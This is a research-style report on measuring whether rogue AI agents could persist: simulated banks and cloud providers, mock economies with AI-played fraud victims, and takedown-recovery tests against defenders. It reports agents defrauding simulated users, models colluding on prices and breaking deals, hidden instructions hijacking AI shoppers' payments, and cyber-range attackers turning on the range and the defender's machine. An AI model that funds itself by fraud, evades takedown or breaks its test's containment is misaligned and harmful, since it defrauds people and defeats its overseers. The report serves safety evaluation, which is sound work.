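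A language model wrote a substitute for each tool. Some substitutes were simple programs with fixed behaviour, and others were models that imitated the tool's output based on its description. The imitations used a small model, so each reply was probably cheap.

When a model simulates a service, the service's records can be unreliable. A database keeps a balance unchanged until money moves, but a model has to work out the balance from whatever part of the history it can still see. This may cause no trouble in a test that lasts a few minutes. Over a month, a simulated bank might lose the record of a debt or accept a payment from an account it had already closed, and the agent's survival would then depend on the bank's errors.

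Nöther and colleagues also had a model update the simulated tools whenever the task changed, so that the agent could complete it. This was reasonable because they wanted to see what an agent would do with a working tool, but it would defeat the purpose of a persistence test. If the agent's plan depends on a provider that accepts anonymous customers, the simulation must not create one just because the agent looked for one.

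A mixture of methods would suit persistence tests best. Simulated banks, cloud providers, email and marketplaces need proper databases and careful checks, because money and access depend on them. Coding agents could clone other sites that the tested agent is likely to use. A language model could fill in the rest of the web, such as an obscure blog, and write what simulated people say. The system should save each invented page so that the tested agent finds the same page when it returns.

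### What persistence tests would add

Existing environments mostly test whether a helpful agent can complete a task, so they leave out or simplify many of the difficulties a rogue agent would face.

| Part of the test | Usual arrangement | What persistence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The agent starts logged in or receives a password. | The agent has to apply, and a provider can refuse or close the account. |
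| Payments | The agent makes a purchase as part of a task. | Bills keep arriving, and unpaid ones have consequences. |
| Time | The task ends after a limited number of steps. | The agent operates for weeks of simulated time. |
| Reset | The tester restores everything after each task. | Losses last until the end of the run. |

Some of these simplifications were deliberate. When the WebHarbor team tried an existing set of tasks on live websites, bot-detection systems blocked about 38% of the tasks. Leaving these systems out of a copied site makes it better for training a shopping assistant. But they are one of the obstacles that a persistence test should measure, so copies used for that purpose need them put back, along with identity checks for new accounts.

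Nobody outside a bank is likely to know exactly how strict its fraud checks are, and small differences matter over a month. If a bank has a 5% chance of freezing the agent's account each week, the account has an 81% chance of lasting four weeks. At 20% a week, that falls to 41%, the same as calculated earlier for weekly takedowns. Testers should therefore run the same agent at several levels of strictness and publish all the results, because a single figure would mostly reflect their guess about how strict the bank is.

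Billing has to continue even when the agent does nothing. An agent with $200 that rents one processor at a dollar an hour would run out of money in just over eight days. The mock provider needs a policy for late payment, such as sending a reminder, allowing a few days' grace and finally closing the account. An agent might survive by negotiating an extension, so the provider's support staff should be able to grant or refuse one.

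A closure should also affect the rest of the simulation. If the email provider closes the agent's account, the agent may no longer receive the codes it needs to log in to its bank. If the bank freezes the agent's money, the agent may lose its server a week later. These delayed effects are much of why recovering from a takedown is difficult, and a test that resets after every task can't measure them.

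Running the test for a month of real time would be slow, so testers will want a clock they can speed up. The clock should jump forward only when the agent chooses to wait, for instance while a bank reviews its application. If the clock ran 30 times faster throughout, the month would take one day, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take only 288 actions per simulated day, compared with 8,640 in real life. This would make it unfairly slow at everything, including answering customers and reacting to a takedown.

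When the clock jumps, the provider must charge for the hours that passed, emails must arrive with the right dates, and defenders must get their share of the time. The environment also needs enough material to last. The mock restaurant service that Jang and colleagues built has tables available on 31 dates, which is plenty for their tasks, but the dates would run out soon after a month-long test ended. Other sites would need new products, news and messages each day, or the agent might notice that nothing was changing.

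Saved states would be particularly useful in these tests. A tester could save the whole environment, including the agent's own memory, just before a takedown on day 10 of a 30-day run, then replay the remaining 20 days 20 times. This would require 410 simulated days, compared with 600 for 20 complete runs. But every replay would begin with the same ten days of chance events and decisions, so the results would apply to that situation more than to the agent in general.

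### The cost of building

AI companies rarely publish what they pay for copied websites, so the clearest evidence of cost is the labour that open projects report. In November 2026, the WebHarbor team reported that 57 people had built its 153 sites and 3,518 tasks over about five months. Each site went through two or three rounds of review lasting one or two hours each, so review took two to six hours per site, or 306 to 918 hours for the whole collection.

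The reviewers were volunteers. Paying them $50 an hour would have cost $100 to $300 per site, or at most about $46,000 in total. The full price would be higher, because this leaves out the time people spent guiding the coding agents and the cost of running those agents. Even that price wouldn't cover the fraud rules and links between services that a persistence test requires.

Coding agents have almost certainly lowered the cost of writing a copied site. WebArena, an influential collection built by hand, had six sites in 2024. In 2026, CUA-Gym reached 98 using agents alone, and WebHarbor reached 153 using agents and human reviewers. This is only indirect evidence, because the collections differ in quality and no project compared how long the same site takes to build with and without an agent. The defects in the pilot study also suggest that people have moved from writing code to checking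 it, which may be most of the remaining labour cost.

A team building a persistence test could start with existing copies of websites and spend its money on the few services that determine whether an agent survives. Each of these will cost more to build than a recipe page or an online shop, because the work requires specialists who know how banks and cloud providers respond to abuse. Coding agents can't learn this by exploring a public website.

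### The cost of running and updating

Computers for the simulated environment are fairly cheap. The virtual machine that Jang and colleagues released in 2026 needs four virtual processors and eight gigabytes of memory, and starts in about 90 seconds. If renting one costs 20 cents an hour, a thirty-day run costs $144. Running the agent's model on one graphics processor would add the $720 a month calculated earlier, for a total of $864. The tester would pay this in real money, separate from the mock money the agent uses for its simulated bills. Simulated people and defenders would add to the total, and skipping idle time would reduce it.

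The number of runs matters more. Suppose an agent's true chance of lasting a month is 41%, as in the earlier example with four takedowns. Twenty runs would cost about $17,000 and give an estimate with a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. A hundred runs would narrow the margin to about 10 points but cost about $86,000. Testing several models at several levels of bank strictness would multiply the cost again.

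Using the most capable models can cost much more than a single processor. In their 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues ran 7,224 short trials but left out some combinations of model and instructions because leading models were expensive. A month-long run would use a model for far longer than one of those trials, so testers may have to choose between testing the best models and repeating the test often enough to trust the result.

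Grading with another model adds to the cost. Jang and colleagues used 1,191 criteria for their 184 tasks, and a model read the complete record of a run once for each criterion it had to judge. Their agents could make at most 100 model calls per task, whereas an agent that acted once a minute for thirty days would take 43,200 actions, and rereading all of them for each criterion would be expensive. Querying databases is a much cheaper way to answer many of the important questions, including when the agent lost its server and how much money it had left.

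Copies also become outdated. By 2026, 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a 2024 collection, were obsolete because the real websites had changed. A copy keeps working when the original changes, which is useful for comparing models over time, but it gradually becomes a test of whether an agent could have persisted on an older internet. For ordinary requests, testers can record new replies from the real services and rerun their automated checks to find what has changed. They have no comparable way to keep up with banks' fraud checks, which can change without the website looking any different.

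## Mock economies and simulated fraud victims

A copied bank and cloud provider can charge an agent for its server, but somebody also has to pay the agent. In a mock economy, the tester decides who the customers are, how much money they have and how readily they hand it over. These decisions can affect the result more than the agent's skill. Researchers have built simulated shops, markets and social networks, mostly for other purposes. A project called Spore.fun let agents raise real money from real traders.

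### What a mock economy needs

Prices have to affect sales, or the agent could pay any bill by charging more. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows one way to do this in a test where an agent runs a simulated vending machine. For each product, a language model chooses a usual price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price changes. Suppose ten cans of a drink normally sell each day at $2, with an elasticity of −2. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales by 40%, to six cans, and daily revenue falls from $20 to $14.40. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

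Competitors also matter, because if nobody can undercut the agent or copy its best idea, one lucky discovery in the first week could pay its bills for the rest of the month.

Vending-Bench calculates total sales and has no individual customers, which is reasonable for simulating snack sales. A test that includes fraud needs simulated people with limited money and a memory. Someone who pays the agent $50 should have $50 less to spend, remember what happened and perhaps warn others. If victims forgot everything overnight, an agent could defraud the same person every day.

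The mock economy also needs ways to take money back. Marketplaces charge fees, cheated customers demand refunds, and a bank may freeze a balance while it investigates. Delays can be as damaging as losses. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage a network of vending machines, mentions another recent test, E-Commerce Bench, in which online stores have to wait to be paid for their sales. The agent with $200 in the earlier billing example would still run out of money after about eight days, even if a marketplace owed it $1,000 payable on day 14.

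The agent must be able to go broke. Vending-Bench ends a run if the agent can't pay a $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. In a persistence test, a bankrupt agent should lose its server, but the run shouldn't necessarily end, because a copy elsewhere might still be operating.

### A month's budget for one agent

Suppose an agent rents a processor for a thirty-day month at the dollar an hour assumed earlier, which comes to $720. It earns $400 from honest work after fees. It also makes a dishonest offer to 2,000 people, and each person who accepts pays $50. It loses two payment accounts, each holding $60 and costing $20 to replace, for a total loss of $160. These figures are all invented. To show how much one setting can matter, the table varies only the share of people who pay.

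| Share who pay | Income from fraud | Total income | Server and lost accounts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 | $500 | $880 | −$380 |
| 0.4% | $400 | $800 | $880 | −$80 |
| 0.5% | $500 | $900 | $880 | $20 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $1,400 | $880 | $520 |
| 4% | $4,000 | $4,400 | $880 | $3,520 |

The agent fails if eight people out of 2,000 pay and survives if ten do. A tester who set the share of people who pay at 1% would conclude that the agent can support itself, and one who set it at 0.1% would conclude that it can't, although the agent did the same things in both tests.

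The settings also interact. If the payment company closed an account after every five victims, an agent that persuaded 1% of people to pay would lose four accounts instead of two, and its surplus would fall from $520 to $360. Publishing the break-even point, about one person in 208 under the original settings, would be more useful than publishing a single verdict, because readers could compare it with whatever evidence exists on how often people pay.

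### Vending machines and the price of a processor

Vending-Bench was an early attempt to measure whether agents can run a business over a long period, and Backlund and Petersson say it also tests the ability to acquire capital. Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, stock a vending machine and set prices. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers.

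Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844.05. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Sonnet wrongly believed that its deliveries had arrived and later decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

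Net worth included unsold stock, which an agent can't use to pay for servers. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

Those models date from early 2025, and Andon Labs, the AI safety testing company behind the benchmark, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, a gain of about $21 a day. That is slightly less than the $24 a day for one processor.

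*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported on a test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it started with $500, it gained about $29 a day.

So the best agents now earn roughly enough in this simulation to rent one processor. But Opus 5 is far too large to run on one, so its earnings would not cover its running costs. The agents also paid only $2 a day for their machines. If an agent had been charged $24 a day from the start, it would have had less to spend on stock and would have used up its $500 within three weeks unless sales had started.

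Vending-Bench 2 may be closer than the earlier version to a test of self-funding. According to an unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, its instructions mention a cost of $100 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model writes. If the benchmark deducts this cost, the agent has to consider whether thinking about a sale is worth the money, as it would if it paid for its own computing power.

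The competition also shows why rivals belong in a mock economy. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the models agree on a minimum price, but soon sold below it. An agent's income depends partly on whether its rivals keep their promises, so testers should vary the rivals as well as the customers.

A high score can also mean that the economy is easy. In AutoVend, where every restocking trip costs money, four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. A persistence test should include a program like this. If the program also survives the month, the agent's survival is weak evidence of its intelligence.

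Agents have had more trouble running real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described it as close to success but failing in curious ways. For a second phase, Anthropic gave the agent better inventory management and a system for tracking customers, because it thought a lack of tools had held the agent back. A rogue agent would have to find or build such tools itself.

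### Emergence World

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* is a virtual town with more than 40 locations, where agents lose energy over time and must earn more through their actions to stay in the simulation. In vending tests, by contrast, an agent that runs out of money has failed at a task. Agents in the town can talk, vote and work. They also have tools for punching, intimidation and setting fires, although the rules prohibit theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

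In 2026, the company ran five versions of the town for about 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of models.

| Model in the town | Recorded "crimes" | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | The count was still rising at the end. |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died. |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days. |
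| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days. |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten were alive on day 16. |

The company decided what counted as a "crime", and a single use of a tool that the designers provided may count as one. The totals also depend on how long each town lasted. Gemini's 683 crimes and Grok's 183 both average about 46 a day, so the Grok agents broke the rules about as often until their town collapsed.

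For persistence, the most useful comparison is between GPT-5 Mini and Claude. Both groups kept almost entirely to the rules, but the GPT-5 Mini agents died within a week because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive, while the Claude group survived intact. Good behaviour and the ability to survive were clearly separate, and counting only offences would not have revealed this.

Claude agents did commit crimes in the mixed town. The company suggests they picked up the behaviour from other agents, though it says it isn't making causal claims about the models. If the effect is real, an agent's choice between honest and dishonest income may depend on which other agents are in the mock economy.

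The company ran each version several times and says that the overall patterns were consistent, but it published figures from only one "representative run". In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University considered the platform useful for exploring what could happen, but not as a forecast. Adrian Kosowski of the AI company Pathway warned against overinterpreting single runs. (One line in the article credits a single agent with all 683 crimes, but the count covers ten.)

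Emergence World is also a poor test of self-funding, because agents earned energy from the simulation itself and didn't need to find customers. Their victims were other agents in the town. The agents had live internet access, which would be unsafe in a test that encouraged fraud.

### Customers played by AI

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), up to 100 AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers among 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. An assistant might have to find a restaurant that served a particular dish and had live music. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an offer. The researchers valued a suitable order at twice the average price of its items and an unsuitable one at nothing, so an assistant could lose its customer money by choosing badly.

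The assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This bias would distort a test of self-funding because an AI agent can reply within seconds. In a mock economy with customers like these, it could earn a good income from speed alone, even if its prices were worse than its competitors'.

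Dishonest businesses also gained sales, but only from some customers. The researchers had businesses invent awards and reviews, spread fear about rivals, or hide instructions to the assistants in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A tester could therefore make fraud look hopeless or highly profitable by changing the model that plays the customers.

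The results from Bansal and colleagues are more relevant to a future in which people delegate their shopping to AI than to human shoppers, because the researchers did not intend the assistants to behave like people. A rogue agent might well sell to such assistants. In the market they tested, neither side learned from earlier deals, so a business that cheated one customer kept its reputation with the next. A persistence test would need refunds and reviews, which the design lets researchers add.

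### Scams on a simulated social network

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied fraud more directly in *When AI Agents Collude Online*. They placed 10 malicious agents among 100 ordinary users on a simulated social network, with language models playing both groups. The malicious agents were instructed to get as many users as possible to transfer money, and could post publicly, chat privately and coordinate with one another. The scams covered 28 common types, including fake investments, jobs and charities.

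Agents running DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users, but this fell to 17% when the researchers stopped them from coordinating privately. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 76.5% of its private conversations, compared with 60.2% for DeepSeek-R1, yet it defrauded only 17% of users. DeepSeek-R1 was much more active in public, which exposed more people to its scams. Persuading someone in a private chat is therefore only one step in earning money from fraud, and testing that step alone could rank the models wrongly.

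The share of users defrauded is also a poor guide to income. With another model, DeepSeek-V3, ten malicious agents defrauded 12% of 100 users, 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500. That is 12, 15 and 7 victims, or roughly one per agent each time. Even DeepSeek-R1's 41 victims come to about four per agent. The study's main measures count victims and successful conversations, so they don't show whether the proceeds would cover a server bill.

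The most important result for a mock economy is that the fraud rate depended on which model played the ordinary users. With DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker throughout, the share of users defrauded was 11% when they were played by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% with the larger Qwen-2.5-72B and 1% with DeepSeek-V3. In the illustrative budget, those rates would leave the agent with $10,520, $3,520 and $520 respectively.

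If testers upgrade the model that plays the victims during a test that runs for years, fraud will seem to get harder even if real people are as easy to deceive as before. Testers should keep an old version of the victims for comparison and publish results for several versions.

The paper also gives 11%, 12% and 15% in different experiments for what appears to be the same match between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, and the variation is unexplained. A difference of that size could decide whether the agent survives if its budget is close to break-even.

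When Ren and colleagues encouraged all the ordinary users to warn each other about scams, the share of them that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded fell from 15% to 2%. Encouraging only half of them worked nearly as well. A mock economy in which victims never talk to each other would therefore greatly overstate what an agent could earn after its first few frauds.

### Facebook's scammer bots

A social media company can build a much more realistic simulated platform, because it owns the real one. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation that Facebook built on its own codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. Bots used test accounts to send messages and friend requests through the same internal systems as real users, while privacy controls kept them away from those users.

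One application simulated scams. A scammer bot learned by trial and error and received a reward for finding suitable targets, which were bots that followed fixed rules. David Paul, who reported on the project for a technology news site, wrote that such bots had the most common vulnerable behaviours of real users, and that WW could simulate hundreds to thousands of users at a time.

Facebook placed an adjustable layer between the bots and the platform to control what each bot could see and do. Engineers could use it to test new restrictions without rewriting the platform, and to search automatically for restrictions that hindered scammers with little effect on ordinary users. For example, the platform might hide likely victims from strangers. This could reduce a scammer's income even if nobody detected the scammer, so a mock economy that includes only account closures would miss part of the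 defence.

WW's designers distinguished "platform realism" (how much of the real system the simulation uses) from "end user realism" (how closely the bots behave like people). WW had a lot of platform realism. The designers considered end user realism unnecessary for many software tests, but said that work on scams needs bots that faithfully copy how normal users respond to bad actors. They listed this as an open research problem, even though Facebook had far more data on real users than an outside tester would.

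Facebook's parent company, Meta, later used simulated users widely. According to *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (2024), more than 21,000 employees had claimed a test user by August 2023, and engineers could create populations that mostly bought and sold goods. A bank or payment company could build something similar around its own fraud checks, which outsiders can't copy accurately. But it might not publish much about the results. Ahlgren and colleagues considered the details of how they impeded scammers too sensitive to publish.

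### How well simulated victims stand in for people

The experiments with language models show that results depend on which model plays the victims, but they don't show which simulated victims behave most like people. Ren and colleagues used no human participants, so the success rates of 11%, 4% and 1% can't be compared with a human rate. RepliBench's results with simulated donors also lack a human rate for comparison.

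Simulated victims may be harder or easier to defraud than real people. A language model may recognise a type of scam because its training data described it, while a tired or lonely person might not. But simulated users may keep talking when a person would stop replying. In the social network study, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of private conversations limited to 5 rounds and 60.2% of those that could last 40. Many people would not exchange 40 rounds of messages with a stranger who wanted money, so the shorter limit may be more realistic for some scams.

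Researchers could check the simulated victims against people who agree to take part, although consent changes how those people behave. The 2023 phishing test provides no evidence of how a real target would respond, because the overseers supplied the student's replies.

Small samples also make it hard to estimate how many people an agent could defraud. If one person in 10,000 would pay for a particular dishonest offer, a study with 1,000 volunteers would have about a 90% chance of finding no victims. But finding none would also be compatible with a true rate as high as three in 1,000. The tester therefore couldn't tell whether an agent that contacted 10,000 people would receive about one payment or thirty.

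The best real figure mentioned so far, about one purchase per 12 million spam emails, is useful mainly as a warning. It is far lower than any rate in the social network study, but the two measure different things. The emails were impersonal, and most probably went unread or into spam filters, while the simulated scammers had a small, captive population and time to build trust. A rogue agent that wrote personal messages would probably do better than the spam and worse than the simulated scammers, but the range between those rates is enormous.

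Even an accurate success rate per person would not give the rate for a whole market, because an agent first has to reach people, and platforms limit how many it can contact. It also competes with human criminals for the same victims. If a scam works, others copy it, banks start to recognise it and news reports warn people about it. A tester can add each of these effects to a mock economy, but each one requires another estimate. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, a paper about Facebook's WW simulation, identifies checking simulation results as a central challenge, even though Facebook could compare its results with a real platform.

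### Spore.fun

Spore.fun didn't need simulated customers because its agents operated in real markets. The company Phala Network launched the project in December 2024, and Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for computing with the money it raised. If an agent's token reached a market value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value by a deadline, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

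The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025, all 13 were gone, but the original was still running, with $114,072.45 in its wallet, enough to rent one processor for about 13 years at a dollar an hour. That balance is evidence that an AI agent can attract enough money to pay for computing, but the failure of all its descendants suggests that the income is unreliable.

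Real money also attracted opponents that the designers had not expected. Automated traders, which the developers called snipers, watched the wallets that paid for new launches. When an agent issued a token, the snipers bought the first supply before ordinary traders could, which wiped out a whole generation of agents. The developers first spread each launch across seven possible tokens, which annoyed legitimate buyers, and then had agents abandon launches that looked suspicious. All of this happened within about three months, and it would not have happened in a mock economy where the only competitors were honest businesses.

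Some users repeated insults to an agent until the insults filled its memory and it began to echo them. X also limited how often the agents could post and could require a verified phone number or suspend an account, so even an agent with plenty of money could lose the audience that provided it.

Humans contributed much more than the project's slogan, "AI must be created only by AI", implies. They wrote the software and the rules for reproduction, and they changed the launch method when the agents could not cope with the snipers. The agents ran on Phala's own computing network, so their host wanted the experiment to succeed. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent, so these were not rogue agents as defined here.

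The money came from people too, mostly speculators during a boom in joke cryptocurrencies. They knew they were dealing with AI agents, which was probably part of the attraction for many of them. Hu and Rong describe an earlier agent, Truth Terminal, that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. An agent could raise money this way only by advertising that it was an AI, which would make it easier for the authorities to find. Investors may also lose interest once such agents are no longer a novelty.

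A mock economy could test how much the agents depended on this help. The tester could give them the same starting money, include automated traders that prey on new tokens, and leave it to the agents to change how they launch tokens after the first losses. Another run could begin after the boom, when the same offer attracts a tenth as many buyers.

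## Testing takedown recovery against scripted and human defenders

An agent that pays all its bills can still lose its server if a provider closes its account or a bank freezes its money. A recovery test measures how well the agent recovers from such a loss. Researchers have run parts of such a test, mostly on cyber ranges, but no published test seems to combine weeks of operation with repeated takedowns by a defender who is searching for the agent.

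### How a recovery test would run

A thirty-day test could run as follows:

1. The tester gives the agent a server, a bank account and $500 inside a simulated internet, and tells it to keep operating.
2. For the first week nobody interferes, so the agent can earn money, open more accounts or copy itself if it chooses to.
3. A defender looks for the agent in the kinds of records that a real provider or bank would have, and closes a server, an account or a source of money.
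4. A log that the agent can't reach records the closure and the agent's response.
5. The defender keeps searching until day 30 and can close anything else it finds.

The tester would then report:

- survival: whether any copy is still working at the end
- recovery time: how long the agent takes to resume work after each closure
- cost: what the agent spends on recovering, plus the money and accounts it loses
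- resources left: how many days the remaining money would last, and how many accounts and copies remain

Recovery needs a strict definition, because a spare copy that starts on another server but can't pay for a second day has only delayed the agent's failure. The tester might count the agent as recovered once it has completed a small task and has enough money to run for the next 24 hours.

Average recovery times can also mislead when they leave out the takedowns from which the agent never recovered. Suppose an agent faces one takedown in each of five runs. It recovers in two, four and six hours in three of the runs, and never recovers in the other two. The average of the three successes is four hours, which makes the agent look much more robust than it is. The tester should publish the share of takedowns from which the agent recovered next to the average. If a takedown happens late, such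 as on day 29, and the run ends before the tester can tell whether the agent would recover, the tester should count it as unresolved.

If the defender never finds the agent, the test can't measure recovery. One solution is to run two versions. In the first, the tester shuts down something the agent uses on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, whether or not anyone has noticed the agent, which measures recovery alone. In the second, only the defender can shut things down, so the result also depends on how well the agent avoids notice. An agent that does well in the second version and badly in the first is good at hiding but recovers poorly once found.

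### What counts as surviving

Suppose an agent has copies at three providers. On day 10 one provider closes its account, but the other copies keep running. On day 17 the bank freezes most of its money, and the agent is offline for 50 hours. On day 24 it loses a second server. The last copy reaches day 30 with $40.

This agent passes if the test requires only one working copy at the end. It fails if the test requires recovery from every takedown within 48 hours. It also fails if it must finish with enough money to run for a week, because its $40 covers less than two days at the dollar an hour assumed earlier.

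A larger disagreement is about how hard the defender should try. Forecasts about AI risk have used the ability to "avoid being deactivated" outside a controlled environment as a criterion, and people have read it in two ways. On the easier reading, the agent needs copies at several cloud providers, so that if one provider shuts down a copy, the others can replace it. On the harder reading, the agent has to survive a determined search, perhaps by running on private, secured machines. For a model that needs specialised hardware, this might take a team of human engineers.

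The same agent can get very different results under the two readings. If it has copies at four providers and the defender closes one, it passes every time. If the defender searches for all four and has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the agent has a 59% chance of keeping at least one. If the defender has a 95% chance of finding each, that falls to 19%.

Testers can report how much takedown effort the agent withstood instead of choosing a single pass mark. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and make it robust against varying degrees of security. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly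 robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were markedly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries than at engineering work that is easy to check. METR based these judgements on many kinds of evidence, not on a month of staged takedowns. The judgements are also becoming dated, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

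### Experiments with active defenders

The most relevant experiments are in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested an AI attacker on several closed networks, first with no defender and then with AI defenders. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

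On two of the networks, the attacker had 60 minutes per session to try to collect flags. The other two networks came from a company that provides military and government exercises. Sessions on those had no time limit, and the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of.

| Network and defence | Attacker alone | Attacker against defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
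| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company network, Opus 4.6 defending | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 machines |
| Company network, alias2-mini defending | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines |
| Two-organisation network, either model defending | All 15 machines | 0 of 15 machines |

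The paper's headline result is that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range excludes the weaker defences the paper also reports, against which the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags, and the run in which the attacker took 11 of 13 machines. Most configurations had only one or two runs, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell related products. The results are stronger evidence that an AI defender can make a large difference than they are for any estimate of the typical difference.

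Defending one machine out of 30 achieved almost nothing, because the attacker could use similar machines nearby. The paper credits one of these defenders with preventing 33% of captures, but the attacker also missed 33% of the flags when there was no defender. Recovery tests need runs without a takedown for the same reason. If an agent runs out of money on day 12 without any interference, a takedown on day 10 may have done little to stop it.

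The defenders got perfect scores on the 30-machine network by making every server unreachable, which would also have stopped the owner's customers and staff from using them. Similarly, a cloud provider could defeat every rogue agent by closing all its customers' accounts. The tester should therefore include honest customers and count how many the defender harms. If one of a provider's 10,000 customers is a rogue agent, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would close about 100 honest accounts to catch that agent. A real provider might not tolerate this, and its caution could let an agent survive.

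The closest thing to a recovery attempt happened on the two-organisation network. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get back in and failed. This is evidence that a quick block can hold, but the attacker had not yet taken over any machines. It also kept its own computer throughout, whereas an agent recovering from a takedown may have to replace the server it runs on.

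The comparison with the undefended runs also favours the defenders less than it seems to. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole network, and it took only three machines in its first session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes. The defended sessions lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. The shorter one is probably most fairly compared with the first undefended session, which means the attacker took no machines instead of three. In that defended session, alias2-mini put many of its defences in the wrong places, and the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other protections.

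On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender roughly tripled the time the attacker needed, from about 4 to 12 hours, but still lost. It changed passwords across the network but left its own monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker used that system to recover. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for Opus 4.6, yet it lost nearly twice as many machines and locked itself out after four hours. Detection speed is a poor substitute for measuring what the defender removes.

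These experiments gave the defender advantages it would lack against a rogue agent on the open internet. The defender had full documentation, administrator passwords for every machine and, on the company and two-organisation networks, a 30-minute head start. Outside the experiments, a bank or cloud provider can see only its own part of a rogue agent's activity.

When defenders blocked them, some attackers widened their attack to the range itself, including its management network and the defender's machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to add explicit limits to the attacker's instructions, and ran the attacker and defender on isolated machines. In a recovery test, every takedown would give the agent a new reason to look for a way around the test, so containment has to be stronger than in a test without opponents.

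### Scripted, AI and human defenders

Scripted defenders are the cheapest and the easiest to repeat, because once somebody has written the rules, they cost almost nothing to run and treat every agent the same way. They are also more realistic than they may sound, since automated systems do much of the first work in real defence. PyPI's automated checks, for example, removed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour.

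An agent can learn a scripted defender's fixed rules and then stay within them for the rest of the month. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges for measuring AI attacks, reports that leading AI systems could already alter their attacks to get past defences on the target machines. Surviving a scripted defender is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent could persist, while failing is stronger evidence that it could not, provided that the rules are no stricter than those of real providers.

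AI defenders can investigate and change tactics. In the 60-minute sessions, running the defending models cost between $1.31, with one agent managing all 30 machines, and $63, with a separate agent on each. At the same hourly rates, thirty days would cost between about $940 and $45,000. The true cost could be lower, because the defenders did much of their work at the start. Adding even the lowest figure to the $864 estimated earlier for a month-long run would more than double the total.

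An AI defender may act differently each time, so testers need more runs to separate the agent's skill from random variation in the defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in letting attackers and defenders improve together, since this keeps the exercise from becoming too easy. But if both improve, an agent's score could stay the same while the agent becomes far more dangerous to an ordinary company with old defences. Testers should therefore keep one old defender unchanged for comparison.

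Human defenders are the most realistic for serious cases, in which a fraud investigator calls another bank or a police officer obtains a court order, but they are expensive. At an assumed $75 an hour, keeping one analyst on duty around the clock for thirty days would cost $54,000, and twenty such runs would cost more than $1 million. An analyst who reviews alerts for an hour a day would cost $2,250 per run. With human defenders, the tester also cannot skip quiet periods unless the analyst is on call whenever the simulation's clock stops.

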